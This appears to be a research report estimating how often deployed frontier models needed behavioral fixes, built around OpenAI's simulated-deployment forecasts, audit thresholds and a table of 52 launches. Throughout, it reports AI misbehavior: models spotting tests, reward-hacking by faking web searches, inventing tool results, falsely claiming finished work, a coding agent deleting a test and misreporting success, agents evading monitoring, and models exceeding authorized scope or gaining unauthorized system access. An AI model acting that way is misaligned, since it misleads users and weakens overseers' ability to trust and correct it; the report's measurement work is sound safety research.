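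Traditional safety tests don't measure how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, because testers choose prompts that are likely to cause trouble. A model that fails 5% of these tests might misbehave in one ordinary conversation in 1,000 or one in a million. Models can also distinguish these tests from real conversations, and a model that behaves better when it classifies a conversation as a test will look safer than it is. GPT-5.2 labeled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

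### How a simulated deployment works

The method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, stripped of identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies, with an automated audit, for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for each kind, and count the replies that a grading model marks as faulty. The faulty share is the forecast.
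5. After launch, apply the same grading to real replies from the new model and compare.

For example, if the grader marks 20 of 200,000 simulated replies as lying about a web search, the forecast is 10 per 100,000.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 Thinking, and about 200,000 each were with the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The GPT-5.4 forecasts covered 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven concerned harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty.

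The team filed its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, and revised them on April 20 after making the simulation more realistic. The final forecasts came more than six weeks after launch, but the team didn't look at the real results until April 21. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective, which makes them weaker evidence.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared how well the simulation and OpenAI's usual method predict whether a fault will become more or less common with a new model. The usual method is a set of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The comparison covered nine kinds of harmful content across three launches, 27 cases in all. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of those 13 (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 27 cases, including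 the small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of the difficult prompts on extremism, so the test showed no change while the real rate rose, fell and rose again. All three misses therefore come from the same weakness in the test. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 cases out of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7, a difference that could easily be chance.

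Forecasting the size of a rate is harder. OpenAI reported a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a fault with a true rate of 10 would be about 15 or 6.7. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| States as fact something its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
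| Claims to have finished a task when it hasn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Misstates or invents the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Uses the browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encourages harmful emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforces delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Gives unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

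The rate of invented tool results tripled, almost exactly as forecast. The least accurate forecast was for the browser habit known as calculator hacking. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have given a much closer estimate of 11.0.

The simulation was closer than that assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was no better, so the team's main hypothesis failed. The simulation did better when behavior actually changed, which is when a developer most needs a warning, and was closer in 8 of 11 such comparisons.

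To find the source of the errors, the team simulated GPT-5.4 on its own past conversations. Because the user requests were the same, any gap between the simulated and real replies had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation, and the team has since corrected one likely cause, a difference between the software it used to generate replies and the software that serves the public. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

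The simulation's prediction for calculator hacking was off by the largest ratio, but its error on emotional dependence may matter more. It predicted a slight fall, and the rate rose by a factor of 2.5. Encouraging a lonely person to depend on a chatbot could plausibly lead to injury, so this is level 3 behavior. But Williams and colleagues describe no correction, so the rise fails the third test and is not included in the main count.

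The table also shows why evidence of bad behavior is not enough to count a problem as serious. GPT-5.4 reinforced delusional or similar beliefs in about one reply in 19,000 and gave unsafe help with self-harm in about one in 27,000. If any rate above zero counted, every frontier model would have a serious problem. The tests for disclosure and for a response separate faults that surprised a developer from the low rate of failure it expected and accepted.

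Misbehavior rates also change while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues tracked misbehavior week by week and found that the typical change during one model's time in ChatGPT was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt and in what people ask may each account for some of this. A measurement taken at launch is therefore not enough to establish how a model will behave two months later.

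### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic and then behaves as though it had searched the web, first appeared in GPT-5.1. For example, when a user asks ChatGPT for the monthly payment on a loan, the number may be correct, but the user is misled about where it came from and may trust it more than a plain calculation.

OpenAI classes this behavior as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. That classification suggests the problem was in the model's weights. The behavior's rate in GPT-5.1 was the highest of any misaligned behavior in the study. It fell to 11.0 per 100,000 in GPT-5.2 and rose again in GPT-5.4.

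Williams and colleagues write that their automated audit "would have surfaced" the habit before release. They ran the audit after release, when they already knew about the habit, and they describe the result as limited evidence about one fairly common behavior.

Calculator hacking recurred, and OpenAI evidently didn't know about it at launch. It is level 2 because it misleads people about the basis for an answer. It is less clear that it meets the third test. Its decline in GPT-5.2 suggests that OpenAI changed something, but Williams and colleagues don't identify a cause or a fix, and the behavior later returned. It therefore belongs in the upper estimate of the wider count.

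### One new fault in four deployments

Williams and colleagues knew of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT traffic across the four deployments. One case in four deployments is far too little data to support a base rate of 25%. If every deployment had the same chance of a new fault, this result would be consistent with any chance from under 1% to about 81%. One in three would be equally defensible, because the team simulated three launches, using GPT-5's conversations as the starting point for the first.

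The numerator includes only kinds of misalignment that OpenAI hadn't seen before. It excludes invented tool results, which tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, because they were already among the 20 tracked behaviors. It also excludes the goblin habit, which began with GPT-5.1, because that doesn't count as misalignment. The mistake that cut GPT-5.2's thinking time is excluded for the same reason, even though it was in effect during the last three weeks of the GPT-5.2 sample. Ordinary flattery isn't a tracked behavior.

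The sample also had no conversations with Instant models, so it couldn't show GPT-5 Instant's weak response to distress. It excluded ChatGPT Enterprise customers, API and Codex traffic, conversations with attached files, Temporary Chats, and users who had opted out of letting OpenAI use their data. Some of these exclusions probably remove riskier material, because a coding agent can do damage that a chat reply cannot, and people may prefer a temporary chat for something they are ashamed of.

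An outside study of coding agents suggests what the excluded traffic might contain. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organization Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions from a public dataset and Transluce's own coding work. Around 2% of sessions included a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and around 2% included a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. One agent deleted a test it couldn't convert, then reported that it had converted the set. In ChatGPT, GPT-5.4 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 0.26% of replies. That rate isn't directly comparable with the 2% for misrepresented success, because a coding session contains many steps and the agents were different, but the gap suggests that rates measured in chat are a poor guide to how agents behave.

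OpenAI has also begun to simulate agents. Letting an unreleased model edit real files or send real requests could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so a second model imitates the tools' responses. At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. After the team gave the second model the original session, a matching copy of the code and records of past tool responses, that share rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

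Even in the traffic it covered, the audit could be relied on only for fairly common faults. The team assumed that it would notice any new kind of fault that appeared at least ten times. In a sample of 700,000 replies, a fault with a rate of 0.00286%, or one in 35,000, would appear 20 times on average:

700,000 × 0.0000286 ≈ 20

A fault occurring at the threshold rate would have about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The team allowed for as many as ten new faults, which raises the chance of missing at least one to at most 5%. These limits give the threshold of about 0.003%, which applies only to GPT-5.4. By the same rule, the other three models, with samples of 200,000 each, would have a threshold of about 0.01%, or one in 10,000.

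The threshold also depends on the assumption that ten cases are enough for the audit to notice a fault. Calculator hacking is the only real fault that supports this assumption.

### The arithmetic of rare faults

Very rare faults are mostly out of reach of a random sample. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in a million is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

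So a test of a million conversations would miss it about nine times in ten. The last column of the table assumes a hypothetical service with 100 million conversations a day.

| Fault rate, per conversation | Chance of at least one case in a million | Cases per day after launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | More than 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 63% | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 10% | 10 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 1 |

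A developer would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10-million failure once. OpenAI's team assumed its audit would detect a failure that appeared ten times, which would take about 157 million conversations for the same chance. The public would have that many conversations in less than two days. Release is therefore the first test large enough to find the rarest failures, and a severe failure can hurt people before anyone sees a pattern.

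Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose that a dangerous answer occurs once in 10 million conversations overall, but only in conversations about medication, which make up one in 1,000. Within that group the rate is one in 10,000, so 100,000 such conversations would contain about ten cases. This works only if the developer knows which conversations are risky. It would not have helped detect a fault like Grok's remarks about South Africa in answers about baseball.

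The simulation may also miss faults that build up over a long conversation with the new model, as Bing's hostility did in 2023, because it generates only one reply and takes the earlier turns from a conversation with the older model. In preliminary experiments, the team found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests that an evaluation partner had mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It later found the fourth among transcripts that the scan had missed.

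The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the same four cases and no others as severe. A random sample of one million transcripts from the full 481 million would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of the four. These incidents happened in tests, not in public use, so the count excludes them.

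### Searching live conversations for unknown faults

After launch, a developer can search real conversations for faults without listing them in advance. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Reasoning models look for conversations in which the user's mood worsens. They assess whether something ChatGPT did wrong might explain the change, quote the evidence and rate the severity from 0 to 7. The system then groups similar cases to show patterns.

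The judges found some faults that users had described and others that users apparently hadn't noticed. In one conversation, a person who had felt a strong earthquake asked where it was centered. ChatGPT gave details of a different earthquake, from outdated sources, and repeated them when the user objected. In another, ChatGPT promised to work in the background and reported progress on work it couldn't do, while the user waited for hours. A third user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data, and the code deleted entire rows without a confirmation prompt or a backup.

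Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec. Mood is therefore useful for an initial search but is a weak signal by itself. To use invented figures, if 1% of ordinary conversations and 2% of worsening ones contained a violation, 98 of every 100 conversations selected by mood would contain none. The judge models have the harder task of detecting the faults, and they have improved. GPT-5 detected faults more reliably than o3, an earlier reasoning model, which did better than its predecessor o1.

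As a check, Sheahan compared the judges' findings for GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 with what people already knew about those models. From the conversations alone, the judges found that GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements than GPT-4o and was less colloquial, which matched users' complaints that GPT-5 was cold.

Because the method starts from unhappy users, it can miss faults that users like. The flattering version of GPT-4o made many people happy, at least at first, and a person whose delusion ChatGPT is encouraging may grow more cheerful as the conversation goes on. Finding these faults requires a method that doesn't depend on the user's mood, such as using the graders for delusion and emotional dependence in the later simulation study.

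Sheahan's examples don't add any episodes to the count, because she doesn't say how often each fault recurred or what OpenAI changed in response. In one example, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row with nearly the same offer to continue, until the user told it to stop. This resembles the teasers that OpenAI later reduced in GPT-5.3 Instant.

### Faults that OpenAI knew about before release

A fault that the developer discloses before release is not a surprise, even if users dislike it just as much. GPT-6 Luna, one of the cheaper GPT-6 models, is an example. OpenAI launched it in September 2026 and updated it in October. The system card for the update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (OpenAI, October 7, 2026), disclosed that Luna's scores on safety tests for users under 18 had fallen.

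Weaker protection for children could plausibly lead to injury or abuse, so the drop might well have been a level 3 problem if OpenAI hadn't disclosed it. It doesn't count because OpenAI reported the scores at release. The disclosure test can therefore exclude the more dangerous of two faults in the same model, since Luna's probable tendency to flatter, which OpenAI corrected three weeks after release, counts as a minor fault.

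A score in a system card discloses a problem better than a line in source code does, since OpenAI writes these cards to inform the public about safety. But few parents will read one, and those who do can't tell from a lower score what the model might say to their child. If teenagers kept running into a specific danger that nothing in the card suggested, and OpenAI then corrected it, that would count as a separate episode.

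On October 8, one day after the system card was published, the child safety group Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk and reported failures in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The rating is a reason to look for an episode, but it doesn't establish one in Luna, and the close timing doesn't connect it to Luna's scores. The group had tested extensively before publishing, so most of its testing must have come before the update. It also tested a product, which has its own instructions and filters.

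OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, before its public release. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the model, which was due to power ChatGPT and Codex, did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the scope its user had authorized and how it reported its own actions. Pearl quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the model would sometimes use outside tools and services "even if it might be unsafe".

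The same model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had improved on laziness, which users complained about in GPT-4 in 2023. The two results may be connected. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and getting it to persist through obstacles. Training a model not to give up could also teach it not to stop and ask. If so, fixing one fault can introduce a worse one, and a developer that tested only for laziness would have recorded the new model as an improvement.

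OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra during a run of launches. Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that the company had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before news of the cancellation came out. OpenAI continued the 6.1 generation after the cancellation, publishing a system card for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on October 26.

Two months earlier, OpenAI employees had been given limited access to a different unreleased model, trained for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that their use revealed failures that the company's existing tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring that follows a whole task instead of single steps, and then restored limited access.

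A warning before release has an effect only if the developer acts on it. OpenAI released GPT-4o's April 2025 update even though testers had doubts about it. It also released GPT-5.5 after its own tests showed that the model was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most of the categories measured in coding work. The comparison with GPT-6.1 Astra is loose, because the declines may have differed greatly in size and severity.

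### How early catches change the base rate

GPT-6.1 Astra never launched, so it is in neither the numerator nor the denominator of the base rate. The base rate therefore measures how often faults get past a developer's checks, and is a weaker measure of how often training produces them. For example, suppose developers train 20 models, 10 of which have a serious fault, and every fault they miss or ignore is discovered after launch and leads to a fix.

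| Faults found before release | What the developers do | Models launched | Models counted as having a serious problem | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch all 20 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 4 | Repair the four models, then launch | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| 4 | Cancel the four models | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| 4 | Launch all 20 and disclose the four faults | 20 | 6 | 30% |

The base rate excludes faults disclosed at release, so it is the same whether developers repair four faulty models or only disclose their faults, even though disclosure alone leaves four more faulty models in public use. A developer could therefore lower its rate considerably by disclosing more faults in its system cards. If the rate falls over several years, the cause could be safer training, better tests or fuller disclosure, and distinguishing these requires records of what developers found before each launch.

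Better measurement after release raises the recorded rate of problems. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behavior to all public use in which the model uses tools. Such monitoring can find faults that no user would have reported, as it did with the o4-mini snapshot in June 2025. If OpenAI fixes and announces more of these faults, its recorded rate will rise even if its models are no worse.

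Outsiders can check some of this with publicly available data. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. They were right about which of two models behaved better 63.9% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. These forecasts are too imprecise to establish any single fault, but the same conversations could be used to test any company's models, including those of developers that publish no measurements.

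Problems found before release matter most in copies that leave the developer's control. Someone who stole the weights of GPT-6.1 Astra would have a model that OpenAI cancelled because of its faults, and counts based on launched models would omit those faults.

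## How many launched models needed a fix, and how serious the problems were

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI publicly released at least 52 leading models between November 2022 and early December 2026. Developers later corrected at least one confirmed behavioral fault in 18 of them (35%). Thirteen (25%) had a fault of level 2 or above. Three (6%) had a serious one: GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Grok 3.

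### The launch list

Each flagship name or point release gets one row. Smaller or special versions and later snapshots share that row, so GPT-6 includes Astra, Sol and Luna, and Claude 4.5 includes Sonnet, Haiku and Opus 4.5. The launch date is the day the first general-purpose model in the row became available to the public.

The table leaves out models that only approved organizations can use, such as GPT-6 Cyber and Anthropic's Mythos models. Omitting Mythos 5 loses little information, because Anthropic describes it as the same underlying model as the public Claude Fable 5, with some safeguards lifted.

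Launch dates sometimes differ between sources. endoflife.date, a site that tracks software versions, covers only stable models in OpenAI's API. It dates GPT-3.5 Turbo to March 2023, three months after ChatGPT launched with GPT-3.5, and o1 to December 2024, although OpenAI had released a preview in September. Both endoflife.date and *ChatGPT — ریلیز نوٹس*, the Urdu edition of OpenAI's release notes, give April 23, 2026 for GPT-5.5.

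GPT-6 has no exact release date. OpenAI's *Changelog* for API developers lists Astra as released on September 3, 2026, but that same day OpenAI told ChatGPT users that only a limited set of organizations had access. By September 9, Astra was available in voice conversations on some plans.

In the tables, the numbers in parentheses are severity levels. The last column holds doubtful cases, which count only in the upper estimate.

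| OpenAI model | Launch | Confirmed faults | Upper estimate only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Nov 30, 2022 | None found | Garbled answers (2) |
| GPT-4 | Mar 14, 2023 | None found | Bing's hostility (3) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Nov 6, 2023 | Laziness (2) | |
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | Flattery (3); missed image requests (2) | |
| o1 | Sep 12, 2024 | None found | |
| o3 and o4-mini | Jan 31, 2025 | Content flags (unrated) | Content flags (3) |
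| GPT-4.5 | Feb 27, 2025 | None found | |
| GPT-4.1 | Apr 14, 2025 | None found | |
| GPT-5 | Aug 7, 2025 | Weak response to distress (3); router failure (2); language switching (2); cold tone (1) | |
| GPT-5.1 | Nov 12, 2025 | Goblins (1) | Calculator hacking (2) |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 11, 2025 | Shortened thinking (2) | |
| GPT-5.3 | Mar 3, 2026 | Teasers (1) | |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 5, 2026 | Goblins (1) | |
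| GPT-5.5 | Apr 23, 2026 | Goblins (1) | |
| GPT-5.6 | Jul 9, 2026 | None found | Unreliable facts (2) |
| GPT-6 | Sep 3–9, 2026 | Poor image understanding (2); flattery (1) | |
| GPT-6.1 | Sep 29, 2026 | None found | |
| GPT-6.2 | Nov 17, 2026 | None found | Hidden failures (3) |

Some fixes are easy to miss. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how its software encoded images, which had made both models worse at understanding them. It advised customers to rerun their evaluations and retry affected work. The bug is level 2 because a model that misreads a chart or a screen gives misleading results. The fix appears in neither the ChatGPT notes nor Releasebot's copy of the model list.

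Anthropic's *Release notes* for its apps and *Claude Platform release notes* for its API give exact dates for its launches since September 2025. Earlier launches appear by month. The date in a snapshot's name isn't always the launch date. For example, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists a version of Claude 3 Opus whose name ends in 20240229, but the model came out in March 2024.

| Anthropic model | Launch | Confirmed faults | Upper estimate only |
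|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | Mar 2023 | None found | |
| Claude 2 | Jul 2023 | None found | |
| Claude 2.1 | Nov 2023 | None found | |
| Claude 3 | Mar 2024 | None found | Faulty word choice (2) |
| Claude 3.5 | Jun 2024 | Faulty word choice (2) | |
| Claude 3.7 | Feb 2025 | None found | |
| Claude 4 | May 2025 | Misrouted requests (2); corrupted characters (2) | |
| Claude 4.1 | Aug 2025 | Corrupted characters (2) | |
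| Claude 4.5 | Sep 29, 2025 | Degraded Haiku answers (2) | |
| Claude 4.6 | Feb 5, 2026 | Lost reasoning (2); length limits (2) | Lower default effort (2) |
| Claude 4.7 | Apr 16, 2026 | Length limits (2) | |
| Claude 4.8 | May 28, 2026 | None found | |
| Claude 5 | Jun 9, 2026 | None found | Jailbreaks (3); hidden safeguards (2) |
| Claude 5.1 | Sep 1, 2026 | None found | |
| Claude 5.5 | Sep 22, 2026 | None found | |
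| Claude 5.2 | Nov 9, 2026 | None found | |

The list covers Google, Meta and xAI models only through the end of 2025. Prominent press stories are the main source of information about faults in these companies' models, and none of those stories began after the start of 2026, so "none found" for a 2026 model would mostly mean that nobody had looked.

| Developer | Model | Launch | Confirmed faults | Upper estimate only |
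|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | PaLM 2 | May 2023 | None found | |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 | Dec 2023 | None found | Images of people (2) |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 | Apr 2024 | None found | |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 | Dec 2024 | None found | |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Mar 25, 2025 | None found | |
| Google | Gemini 3 | Nov 2025 | None found | |
| Meta | Llama 2 | Jul 2023 | None found | |
| Meta | Llama 3 | Apr 2024 | None found | |
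| Meta | Llama 3.1 | Jul 2024 | None found | |
| Meta | Llama 3.2 | Sep 2024 | None found | |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 | Dec 2024 | None found | |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Apr 2025 | None found | |
| xAI | Grok 1 | Dec 2023 | None found | |
| xAI | Grok 1.5 | May 2024 | None found | |
| xAI | Grok 2 | Aug 2024 | None found | |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Feb 2025 | Antisemitic posts (3); "white genocide" (2); ignored sources (2) | |
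| xAI | Grok 4 | Jul 9, 2025 | Searches for Musk's views (2); surname (1) | |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | Nov 2025 | None found | Sexualized images (4) |

The date for Gemini 2.5 is that of its first public experimental version, from Apidog's *Google Gemini API*, a copy of Google's changelog.

The cutoff leaves out several Google models. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* date the general release of Gemini 3.5 Flash to May 19, 2026. Gemini 3.6 Flash was released by July 21, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026). Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* lists Gemini 4 in the API by December 3. If the three companies had released ten more models in 2026 and none needed a fix, the share that needed a fix would fall from 35% to 29%, and the share with a serious fault from 6% to 5%.

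### The doubtful cases

Bing's hostility counts against GPT-4 only in the upper estimate, because it appeared in a limited preview before GPT-4 launched. Galactica, a research demo released before ChatGPT, is not in the table. Adding it at level 2 would raise the share of models at that level from 25% to 26%.

The main results do not count Google's faulty images of people against Gemini 1.0, because a separate image model made them. Grok's pictures also come from an image generator, so the same rule excludes its sexualized images of real people, the most harmful episode of all. Counting those images against Grok 4.1, the newest version at the time, would raise the number of models with a serious fault from three to four.

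Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, suspended access on June 12 and began restoring it on July 1. The suspension followed US export controls and a dispute over jailbreaks. Anthropic at first argued that nobody could eliminate all jailbreaks, then promised to build stronger safeguards, according to *U.S. lifts export controls on Claude models*.

The episode belongs in the upper estimate. A withdrawal normally counts as a response, and a jailbreak that unlocked help with cyberattacks would be a level 3 problem, but the weakness fails the disclosure test because Anthropic had already disclosed it. Anthropic had written at launch that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible, and had disclosed that Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a short test. It had also warned that Fable 5's filters would sometimes catch harmless requests,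 so those mistakes don't count either.

OpenAI did not name the models that produced garbled answers in February 2024. The free version of ChatGPT used GPT-3.5 at the time, so the upper estimate includes the fault in the GPT-3.5 row.

### Shares and margins of error

With only 52 models, a few more or fewer faults would change the results noticeably. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the underlying rate that is compatible with a count of this size. The usual formula works badly for rare events. For 3 models out of 52 it gives a range from −0.6% to 12.1%, and a negative rate is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this by moving the center of the range toward 50%, with a larger shift for smaller samples:

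center = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

half-width = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of models and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For serious faults, *p* is 3/52, or 0.0577:

center = (0.0577 + 0.0369) ÷ 1.0739 = 0.088

half-width = 1.96 × √(0.001045 + 0.000355) ÷ 1.0739 = 0.068

The interval therefore runs from 2.0% to 15.6%.

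| | Models | Share of 52 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any fix | 18 | 35% | 23–48% |
| Level 2 or above | 13 | 25% | 15–38% |
| Level 3 or above | 3 | 6% | 2–16% |

These intervals cover only chance, and are calculated as if models were independent. But successive models from one company share data, methods and staff, and sometimes faults. The goblin habit affected at least three OpenAI models, and one bug affected both Claude 4 and Claude 4.1. The real uncertainty is therefore wider, even before allowing for faults that companies never disclosed.

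GPT-5 is the least certain of the three serious cases because its rating is based on how OpenAI responded, not on an admitted fault. Without GPT-5, the share of models with serious problems would be 4%.

### Results by developer

| Developer | Models | Any fix | Level 2 or above | Level 3 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 18 | 10 (56%) | 5 (28%) | 2 (11%) |
| Anthropic | 16 | 6 (38%) | 6 (38%) | 0 |
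| Google | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 6 | 2 (33%) | 2 (33%) | 1 (17%) |

These samples are too small to rank developers by safety. For a developer with six models and no recorded faults, the Wilson interval reaches 39%. Anthropic's zero serious faults in 16 models are compatible with a true rate of up to 19%.

The companies also differ in what they disclose. OpenAI announces changes in tone, and as a result five of its models have confirmed faults that are all level 1 or unrated. Anthropic has no level 1 faults on record, probably because it rarely announces such changes. Five of its six affected models had faults that it explained in its two postmortems. If it had fixed those bugs without telling anyone, it would have only one affected model on record.

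Meta's zero is the least informative result in the table. Anyone can download Llama's weights, and Meta cannot change the copies people already have. It usually makes improvements by releasing a new model. A recurring fault in Llama 3 might therefore never meet the third test, which requires a recorded correction to that model.

### Severity and cause

The 18 models had 24 confirmed episodes in total. Two more OpenAI episodes are not in the main count: the garbled ChatGPT answers and a bug that made ChatGPT's voice mode repeat users' custom instructions. The table covers all 26.

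| Cause location | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Unrated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, certain or probable | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Instructions | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Serving and product software | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Not stated | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 6 | 16 | 3 | 1 | 26 |

Most of the 26 known problems spoiled people's work without obviously endangering anyone. Sixteen (62%) are level 2 and three (12%) are level 3. None is level 4, because GPT-4o's flattery episode covers only the April update.

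At least half of the episodes (13) arose outside the models' weights. The share would be 73% if every unexplained fault did too. No confirmed episode was caused by the filters, but filter faults may be underreported, since a company that loosens an overcautious filter has little reason to announce it.

Two of the three serious faults came from the weights and one from instructions, while all nine serving and product faults are level 2. This fits how the faults work, since a bug that picks the wrong word or loses a model's notes tends to make answers worse at random, whereas bad training or a bad instruction can push every answer in the same harmful direction. With only three serious cases, though, the pattern could be due to chance.

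### Other ways to count

Some readers will care only about faults that came from training, and others only about faults that testers could have found before release. The next table therefore gives the results under different rules for which faults count. The interval in the last column is for serious faults.

| Rule | Models | Any fix | Level 2 or above | Level 3 or above | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
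| Main count | 52 | 18 (35%) | 13 (25%) | 3 (6%) | 2–16% |
| Weights only | 52 | 8 (15%) | 4 (8%) | 2 (4%) | 1–13% |
| Present at launch | 52 | 8 (15%) | 4 (8%) | 1 (2%) | 0–10% |
| Point releases merged | 21 | 8 (38%) | 7 (33%) | 3 (14%) | 5–35% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic only | 34 | 16 (47%) | 11 (32%) | 2 (6%) | 2–19% |
| Launched before September 2026 | 46 | 17 (37%) | 12 (26%) | 3 (7%) | 2–18% |
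| Doubtful cases included | 52 | 26 (50%) | 23 (44%) | 8 (15%) | 8–28% |

"Weights only" includes faults that probably came from training and excludes those with no stated cause. The rate for any fix falls by more than half, mainly because this excludes all six affected Claude models.

"Present at launch" includes faults that were probably there when the affected model or variant was first released. The first two totals match those for weights only, but the models differ. This count excludes GPT-4o, whose flattery arrived with an update eleven months after launch, and adds Claude 4.7, which Anthropic released together with the length limits that hurt its coding. Perfect testing on launch day would have missed two of the three serious faults, those in GPT-4o and Grok 3, because neither fault existed yet.

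Merging point releases counts GPT-5 through GPT-5.6 as one model, and Claude 4 through 4.8 as another. This raises the serious share from 6% to 14%, because the same three serious faults are divided among 21 families instead of 52 models. A company that gives every small improvement a new number will therefore look safer in the main count than one that keeps updating a model under a single name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

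Only OpenAI and Anthropic have published a series of detailed postmortems. If we count only their models, the share with any fix rises to 47%. This figure is a better guide to what companies find when they investigate and publish the results, but OpenAI and Anthropic may differ from the other companies in ways besides openness.

Faults in recently launched models have had less time to appear, but leaving out the six models launched since the start of September 2026 changes each share by only one or two percentage points. One of the six, GPT-6, already has two confirmed faults.

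The upper estimate counts every doubtful case at its highest plausible level. It adds five models to the serious group: GPT-4, o3 and o4-mini, GPT-6.2, Claude 5 and Grok 4.1. Some of these cases are much weaker than others. The complaints about GPT-6.2's hidden failures were only weeks old in early December 2026, while the only doubt about the sexualized images from Grok is which model produced them.

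### Episodes missing from the record

The overlap between OpenAI's two release lists gave an estimate of ten or eleven announced fixes, but the lists are poorly suited to this kind of estimate because OpenAI writes both. It is better to compare OpenAI's routine records with everything that became known through complaints, press reports and postmortems.

The routine records (the model list, the ChatGPT list and the developer changelog) include 10 of OpenAI's 15 confirmed episodes. The other sources include seven. Only two episodes are in both groups: GPT-4o's flattery and GPT-5's cold tone. If *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the overlap, a version of the formula designed for small samples gives

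*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1 = (11 × 8)/3 − 1 ≈ 28

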